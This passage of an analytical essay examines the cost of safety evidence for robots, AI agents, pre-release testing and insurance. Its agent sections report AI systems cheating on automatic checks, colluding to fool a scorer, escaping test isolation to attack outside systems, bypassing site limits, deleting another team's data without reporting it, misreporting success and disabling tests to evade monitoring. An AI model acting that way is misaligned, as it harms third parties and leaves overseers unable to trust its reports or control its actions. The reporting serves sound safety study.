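Manufacturers and their investors have paid for most of the development so far. Agility had an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 on sales of $1.8 million. Its orders for Digit 5 are worth more than $300 million, but they all come from one customer, which Agility describes in its filing as a related party. The orders are therefore weak evidence that independent buyers think the robot is worth its price.

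The employer running a pilot rents the robots and gives up floor space. A Digit 5 costs $8,500 a month, or $102,000 a year, plus a $25,000 deployment fee. The annual rent is about the cost of two full-time workers at $25 an hour. GXO's chief executive says its humanoids haven't yet earned a return and that he expects one in a couple of years, so for now GXO is paying partly to find out whether the robots work.

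Barriers around robots protect workers from most of the physical risk at the employer's expense. Removing them saves the employer space but shifts some of that risk to the workers, unless the new safety functions protect them equally well. In the United States, an injured worker can usually claim compensation through the employer's insurance but can't sue the employer. A robot may spare workers some heavy lifting, but it may also replace them, and an employee who dislikes the test may find it hard to refuse.

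Early buyers of the NEO home robot pay for an unfinished product. They also let a remote operator see inside their homes and may have to deal with breakages. Anyone else in the home shares these risks without having signed an agreement.

1X has to pay its operators, and at $25 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription covers about 20 hours of their time, before the cost of the robot. Like Nolla with its physicians, 1X therefore has a strong financial reason to reduce human control quickly, and it will have to decide how much evidence of safety to collect before doing so.

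## Software agents: cheap test runs and rare failures

A robot that takes two minutes per test run needs 10,000 hours for 300,000 runs. A developer can start thousands of copies of a software agent at once, and if each copy works in an isolated computer system, a failed run breaks nothing important.

The runs can also be cheap. In spring 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, held a public contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in a month. The prizes totaled $171,800, or about 10 cents an attempt. At that price, 300,000 attempts would cost about $29,000, compared with $780,000 for the robot. The $29,000 leaves out computing and the contestants' unpaid time, and a long office task costs far more to run than a short attack. Even so, getting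 enough runs is seldom the main obstacle for software.

The contestants succeeded about once in 29 attempts, so failures were easy to find in the contest. Showing that failures are rare in ordinary use is much harder, because copies of a model share its faults, test tasks differ from real ones, and developers replace models within months.

### Many copies, one set of faults

Suppose a company gives the same 30 tasks to each of 100 copies of an email agent, and all 3,000 runs succeed. If the runs were independent, the company could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. But if the copies always succeed or fail together on each task, the company has only 30 independent trials, and the agent could still fail on about 10% of tasks.

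Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, because language models choose their words partly at random. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that an agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next even if nothing has changed. Repeating a task therefore gives some information, but less than trying a new task would. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, list as an open problem how to calculate failure limits from runs that are not independent.

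Agents that work together can also copy one another's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to pass an automatic check instead of doing the task. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests an agent alone and then deploys it in a team could badly underestimate how often it will cheat.

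Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when about 1,200 of the agents OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to fool the automatic scorer, although they were supposed to work separately. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because the agents were communicating, any failure rate calculated from this episode should count it as closer to one trial than to 1,200.

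### Test tasks and real tasks

Huo and colleagues note that testers have no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. A realistic test needs believable requests, something close to the real computer system, and a way to check what the agent changed outside its own program. In open-source agent projects, only 7–8% of tests cover matters such as security, privacy and speed.

Measured failure rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks and on how closely auditors read the records. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of cheating on cybersecurity exercises. A US government agency found cheating in 0.3% of all runs, and another team found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs and found cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions, in 37.1% of the successful ones. The last two rates are roughly comparable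 because both count only successful runs, and they differ elevenfold.

The wording of the instructions also affects how often agents cheat. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and threatened them with failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate measured under one set of instructions will hold when a customer writes different ones.

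Cheating also makes the tests less reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may seem to have solved a difficult problem when it has only exploited the test. An agent could pass an automatic safety check the same way.

A supplier may replace a model before a company has gathered enough evidence about it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists five new models dated between November 10 and 18, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, dated November 12, cheated in 18.6% of runs on Gray Swan's test, while Gemini 4 Neon, dated six days later, cheated in 8.0%. A careful study of Hydrogen would have been a poor guide to how Neon behaved. Replacing models this quickly also limits how long anyone can test them before release.

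### What 25 scenarios can support

Gray Swan's cheating test consists of 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each agent tries every variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
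|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can contribute up to 4 percentage points. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0%, and so would an agent that cheated in one of every 25 runs in every scenario. Both would score almost the same as the two Claude models, at 4.1%. A buyer would want to know which kind of agent it was getting, because it could keep the first kind away from the type of task where it cheats.

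The test separates the top of the table from the bottom well. To score 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so bad luck in one or two can't explain its score. The gap of 0.3 percentage points between OpenAI's two models means very little, because a single scenario can contribute up to 4 points. If Gray Swan added one scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated, its score would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%. Faisal gives the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%.

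Repeating a scenario shows how consistently an agent cheats in it, but not what the agent would do in a situation that Gray Swan hasn't written. The scenarios are not a random sample of any particular company's work. Even if they were, an agent that never cheated in any of 25 scenarios could still be prone to cheating in about 11% of the situations it would face there.

This test therefore can't assure a company that an email agent will make fewer than 1 serious error in 10,000 tasks. The company can still use the results to avoid the worst models, which is worth a lot at this price. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, including some that it ranks. It has published a policy on such conflicts of interest.

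### Four milestones and forty failures

Some harms, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure without permission, are so serious that developers want to rule them out before they ever happen. An agent will rarely complete such a task from beginning to end, so testers divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a clean sheet if the agent fails every time.

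They apply their method to a 2024 record in which two of Google's early Gemini models each attempted a task with four milestones. Each model made ten unguided attempts at every milestone and failed all 40. The models are long out of date, but the calculation works for any agent with the same record.

Suppose the agent has the same chance p of passing each milestone. The highest p that is consistent with 40 failures, at the 97.5% confidence the researchers use, satisfies

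(1 − p)^40 = 0.025

which gives p = 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Unequal chances that fit the record equally well would give a smaller product, so this is the worst case. If testers instead ran the whole task from the beginning each time, they would need about 61,000 failed runs to reach the same limit. Dividing the task into milestones replaces them with 40 short runs.

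But an agent in use may try again after it fails, and its chance of eventually succeeding depends on how much it loses each time. Suppose that any failure sends it back to the beginning. To finish, it has to pass four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can begin in B − 3 places, so the chance of finishing is at most

(B − 3) × p⁴

This risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. The simple formula slightly overstates the risk because it counts places inside a failed streak where a new streak could not begin.

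If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it still needs four successes, but they no longer have to come in a row. In ten attempts, there are 7 places for a streak of four to begin but 210 ways to choose which four attempts succeed. With an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone, the agent's chance of finishing would be about 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the same 40 failures support a limit of 1% for only ten attempts. With 169 attempts, the agent would finish more than 99.9% of the time.

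| After a failure, the agent | Attempts covered by 40 failures, at 1% risk | Failed test runs needed to cover a million attempts, at 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starts again from the beginning | 169 | about 1,200 |
| Keeps its progress | 10 | about 16 million |

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. While both risks are small, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk for an agent that starts over each time, but multiplies it by about 16 for one that keeps its progress.

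Many software tasks are probably closer to the bottom row. An agent that rents a server but fails to install a program still has the server, and it can save notes about what went wrong. A developer could move these tasks closer to the top row by wiping the agent's files and closing its accounts after every failure, though this would make the agent less useful for long legitimate projects.

### The assumption behind the milestones

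All of these numbers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. It requires that an agent in use be no more likely to pass a milestone, whatever has happened up to then, than it is from the prepared position in the test. This is a version of the transfer assumption, and the milestone tests do not check it.

This assumption could easily be false. An agent that reaches the third milestone on its own may have learned things along the way that an agent placed there by a tester doesn't know. An agent may also improve with each attempt, skip a milestone, or find a route that nobody thought of. The researchers cite earlier work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from milestones can be lower than the agent's actual success rate on the whole task.

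Shared causes undermine the calculation here as much as they do for copies of an email agent. An agent might find a good strategy in 8.8% of campaigns and pass all four milestones in those, but pass none in the rest. A tester who tried a single milestone in each fresh campaign would still see a success rate of 8.8%, but the agent would complete all four milestones 8.8% of the time instead of once in 16,600 tries. Multiplying the four chances is justified only if success at one milestone does not make success at the next more likely.

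Testers could partly check the prediction from the milestones by running the whole task a few hundred times. This would expose a large error like the one in this example, where those runs would produce dozens of successes, but it could not confirm a risk of 1 in 16,600.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that records only success or failure loses information. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single run will probably look as safe as a run with a request it always refuses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

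Researchers can calculate how likely a model is to produce a particular sentence from the probabilities it assigns to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear. They then use the most dangerous requests in the test to estimate how much worse the worst request would be in a much larger collection.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth worst has 1 in a million. The worst of 100 requests would be roughly as bad as the tenth worst of 1,000. So a tenfold increase in requests raises the worst probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that under fairly general conditions the exponent will keep shrinking by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase.

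| Requests | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The test produced no failures, but the forecast is that someone among 100,000 users will send a request that causes one about once in 60 tries. That user can send the request again. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten worst requests rather than just two. They plot −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of the number of requests, so the steady shrinking of the exponent appears as a straight line.

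They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, including tests with only 100 requests, the share fell to 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method forecast too low a probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

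They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question also may not match what it does when it has real tools.

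The forecasts reached at most a thousand times beyond the test, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion would be a millionfold jump. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they did not check this because generating that many requests would have cost too much. They also drew the test and the simulated deployment from the same source. In real deployment, though, people who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the old ones fail, and ordinary users will find new uses for it. Finally, with only ten data points, a different set of test requests can noticeably change the line.

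For agents, cost becomes a problem again. When the researchers could not calculate the probabilities directly, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, for a total of at least a million answers. That is affordable when each answer is a paragraph. If each run of an agent cost $1, the same number of runs would cost at least $1 million, and the developer would have to repeat them for the next model.

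The method is probably more useful after release. A developer can apply it to the requests customers send, update the forecast every day, and intervene when the worst requests start to look dangerous. This would give the developer some warning before the first serious failure, which a count of failures can't do.

### When a test reaches real websites

A developer can make a test realistic by letting the agent use the real internet, but the agent may then accidentally harm outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation.

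Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, then discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access, including one with a fourth incident. It widened the search to about 481 million records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

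Four incidents in 481 million records would be a rate of 1 in 120 million, but that figure is almost useless as a measure of safety. Only runs with an internet connection should count, because an agent without one can't break into anyone's system. The four incidents also aren't independent failures, because the same partner built the tests in which they all happened.

Anthropic's models caused milder trouble on ordinary websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic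 notified each agency and says the real-world impact was minimal.

Even when the harm is minimal, staff at an agency may have to work out what happened, remove a false form or repair the flaw, though they had not agreed to take part in a test. Government testers can cause the same problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents in a British safety evaluation also took unauthorised actions online.

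*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use, because a mock website has only the forms, fees and flaws that its designer thought to include. The agent that exploited a flaw on a real server might have behaved well on a copy without that flaw, in which case Anthropic would have learned about the problem from a customer.

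A developer could recover some of the realism by paying website owners to take part, or by having a person approve every form before the agent submits it. Forms can wait for approval, but the developer would again have to pay supervisors.

### Who pays for evidence after release

Once an agent is on sale, its users run most of the trials. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring, for example by disabling a test after reasoning that it shouldn't. If the sessions are independent, this sample is large enough to estimate each rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, although the rates may differ for other users.

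Suppose a firm runs 1,000 such sessions a month, and each false claim of success takes an employee two hours to discover and correct. At $60 an hour, 20 false claims cost the firm $2,400 a month. The firm eventually gets a working program, and the developer may get a record of the failure it can use to improve the next model. If the employee misses the disabled test, the firm's customers receive software with a fault that the test would have caught.

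*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents. Of its 3,607 reports, 618 describe damage that was costly to repair and 121 describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a small annoyance. The reports show that users bear losses, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

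Reports of agent failures don't include how many tasks the agents performed, much like crash counts published without mileage. Developers have much of that information for their own products, but a customer choosing an agent or an insurer deciding whether to cover one usually doesn't. Third parties are in an even worse position. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with an attack by agents it had not bought, during a test it had not agreed to.

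## How long AI developers test before release

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer. Evidence about how long OpenAI tested later models comes mostly from employees and outside testers who spoke to reporters, often anonymously.

The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three sources said the safety team was under pressure to meet a May launch date, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The Sun Journal reports that employees complained about the schedule but expected the model to pass. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. Futurism reports that one member of the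 company's preparedness team thought there had been enough time.

A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to run their tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester in its headline, who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

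The contrast with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change, because the six months included work to improve the model, while the week for GPT-4o covered one set of tests. The dates of safety reports are easier to check but also inconclusive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that OpenAI launched Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, before publishing the tool's safety report. OpenAI may have finished the tests before the launch and been slow to write them up.

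### Access for outside testers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. A short test is weak evidence of safety, especially if the outside team spends the first few days getting its tools to work with the new model.

Some outside testers may get no time to test a model before release. In September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give their new models to AISI, the British government's testing institute. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

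That same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to hosting outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee and can watch how it trains models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that some had started work by November. Evaluators who are already inside the company don't have to start from nothing a few days before a launch. But the arrangement is voluntary, and no law stops Anthropic from ending it.

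### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

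Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. The company reasoned that if a rival had already released something dangerous, Anthropic's own model would add little risk.

This reasoning works better for misuse than for accidents. If one company's model already gives anyone instructions for an attack, a second model with the same instructions adds little risk, because an attacker needs only one. But if a company's agents do a million extra tasks and wrongly delete files in 1 of every 10,000, they cause 100 extra losses, however careless the rival's agents are. A developer could reasonably use such a clause to relax a filter on dangerous questions, but the clause would be a poor reason to test an email agent for less time.

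In 2023 Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company argued later that year that a pause would hold only if the other leading companies took part and could show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, one of the critics in the article, doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

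### Models that developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to a small group of companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the companies reportedly used it to find thousands of flaws in widely used software, so programmers could fix them before attackers learned of them.

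Glasswing delayed general release mainly to make other people's software safer. Longer testing of Mythos could not have done this, because the model was dangerous when it worked as intended. The restricted release also left much of the work to the people who maintained the faulty software.

Other delays followed accidents. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August it delayed a model called Astra because it feared that hackers would use it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that after disclosing its own break-ins, Anthropic stopped all testing of its models on cybersecurity problems, which meant it learned less about what the models could do.

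Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of case-by-case decisions, and thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He says no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*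 (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably slows AI progress by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

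The estimate is so low because Anthropic has postponed one training run while continuing its research. Whatever its researchers discover in those six weeks can presumably improve the later run.

The six weeks could still be useful. If Anthropic uses them to prevent a theft of its model, the benefit depends little on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. But the delay adds no testing time for the new model, which doesn't exist yet. Anthropic will decide separately how long to test the new model.

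As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The other estimates below are Lifland's.

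| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 14-day wait can cause more than 14 days of delay because it applies to every new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches extreme capabilities. If research stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate a shorter delay because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

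Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but by these estimates even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before one risky internal use, which a test before public release would not cover. But the promise does not require the company to spend those days testing, and it does not mention sales to customers. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

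### Government tests before release

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to test them with simulated attacks. Developers pay for this themselves, and the act sets no minimum number of days for testing.

The US government tests AI models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 its main testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers supply versions with weaker safeguards. Those versions let testers see what a model could do if someone got past its refusals.

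On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). These numbers came from bargaining over the length of the delay, not from a calculation of how much evidence the government needs.

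The order is also narrow, because a classified benchmark of a model's hacking ability determines which models it covers. A model could pass such a review and still make careless mistakes as an email agent. The White House finished the framework for these tests by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge what a completed review would prove.

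Participation is less voluntary than the order suggests, because a company that has just seen the government force a rival's product off the market has a strong reason to volunteer. In June, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, but said this should not become the long-term default (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

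In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the accord's commitments as voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei now wants a law that would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and let the government block a release.

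Taxpayers fund CAISI's staff. The executive order charges developers no fee and says only that its implementation depends on available appropriations. By comparison, a drug company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review an application. Developers mainly lose money through delay. Suppose 50 government testers, each costing $300,000 a year, spend 30 days on a model that would otherwise earn $100 million a month. The testers cost about $1.25 million, and the developer forgoes up to $100 million in sales. The developer would gain by paying for twice as many testers if that halved the testing time.

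### Competition or better tools?

OpenAI's explanation for its shorter tests is plausible because software runs can happen in parallel. A developer needs about 26 times as many copies running at once to fit six months of automatic tests into a week. A thousand copies working on one-hour tasks could complete 300,000 runs in 12.5 days, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 if the runs were independent and none failed.

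Human testing is harder to shorten. A developer could replace ten experts working for six months with 260 experts working for a week, but none of the 260 would get to know the model well. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing. Fixing problems also takes time, and the developer then has to retest the model.

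The evidence for competitive pressure is stronger. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement is about AI progress in general, but the accounts of GPT-4o describe the same pressure on testing. Better tools could explain how OpenAI finished the test in a week, but not why it would plan the party before it had the results.

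Both explanations are probably true. Automation made short tests feasible, and competition gave OpenAI a reason to launch sooner rather than use the saved time for more testing. This is dangerous, as OpenAI showed when it launched a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, despite some expert testers' doubts.

Developers could make their test periods easier to judge by publishing each model's number of test runs, the hours of expert work and the faults they repaired before launch. If a week of testing now finds as many serious faults as six months once did, and few new ones appear after release, testing has become more efficient.

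## Insurance: how many claims it takes to set a price

An insurer can cover almost any agent if the premium is high enough, whereas a regulator has to decide whether the agent may operate at all. To set the premium, the insurer needs to estimate how much harm the agent will cause, and it loses its own money if the estimate is too low.

To set a price, an insurer first multiplies how often claims occur by their average cost. A taxi fleet with 4 claims per million miles, averaging $20,000 each, costs 8 cents a mile to cover. The insurer then adds its expenses, a profit and a margin in case the estimate is wrong. It also has to choose a unit to charge by. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), standard liability policies were not written for robots or robotaxis.

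### The credibility formula

A new fleet has few claims of its own, so the insurer combines its record with a prior estimate, such as the average for similar customers:

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate

Actuaries call the weight Z the *credibility* of the record. One common formula is

Z = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of claims and k is a constant. With k = 270, a fleet with 30 claims gets a weight of 10%, and a fleet with 270 claims gets 50%.

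An older method gives a record full weight once it contains 1,082 claims. Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, shows where the number comes from. The insurer wants a 90% chance that the observed rate is within 5% of the true one. The calculation is the one Kalra and Paddock used to measure a car's death rate to within 20%, with 1.645 in place of 1.96 because the confidence is 90%:

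n = (1.645 / 0.05)² = 1,082

The two methods are closely related. *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (Mahler, 1986) gives a rule of thumb that the full-credibility standard is about eight times k, so a standard of 1,082 would make k about 135. US tax rules apply that standard to pension plans, and a plan with fewer than 100 recorded deaths must use the official mortality table unchanged.

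The figure of 1,082 claims assumes that every claim costs the same. In Atkinson's example, a life insurer has 273 deaths on policies worth between $50,000 and $500,000. For the same precision, it would need four times as many deaths to estimate the death rate and seven times as many to estimate what it will pay out.

Liability claims vary far more. Suppose 99 claims in 100 cost $20,000 and the other costs $5 million. The insurer would need about 56,000 claims to estimate its average cost per mile to within 5%, because the rare large claims make up most of the total. In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), a leading underwriter warns that fewer injuries may not reduce what robotaxis cost insurers in US courts. One verdict like the $243 million one against Tesla in Florida would come to 90 cents for each of Waymo's 271 million driverless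 miles.

### Pricing a car that rarely crashes

At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its fleet would have to drive about 1.6 billion miles to have 1,082 such crashes. It would reach that mileage around the end of 2032 if it kept driving 4 million miles a week. Human drivers in the same areas would have that many crashes in 287 million miles, so an insurer using this standard needs more miles of data to price a safer agent.

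The safer fleet takes fewer miles to price if the insurer measures its error in cents per mile rather than as a percentage. Suppose each injury crash costs the insurer $100,000. Human drivers then cost 38 cents a mile in claims, and Waymo's cars cost 7 cents. A 5% error for human drivers is 1.9 cents, and the insurer could estimate Waymo's cost that closely after only 51 million miles. Measuring error in cents is arguably more sensible, because insurers pay claims in dollars.

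The credibility formula can also be unfair to a safe agent. Waymo has had 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If the insurer uses the human rate of 3.77 per million miles as its prior estimate, its final estimate for Waymo depends heavily on what it counts as n and which k it chooses.

| Number used for n | k | Weight on Waymo's own record | Estimated injury crashes per million miles |
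|---|---|---|---|
| 183 actual crashes | 270 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 183 actual crashes | 135 | 58% | 2.0 |
| 1,024 crashes expected from human drivers | 135 | 88% | 1.0 |
| 1,024 crashes expected from human drivers | 4 | 99.6% | 0.7 |

The first two estimates are implausible. A fleet with 2 crashes per million miles would have had about 540 by now, and chance can't explain why the actual fleet has had over 350 fewer. Counting actual crashes penalises the cars for being safe, because each crash they avoid makes their record count as less evidence. Counting the crashes that the prior estimate predicted avoids this problem.

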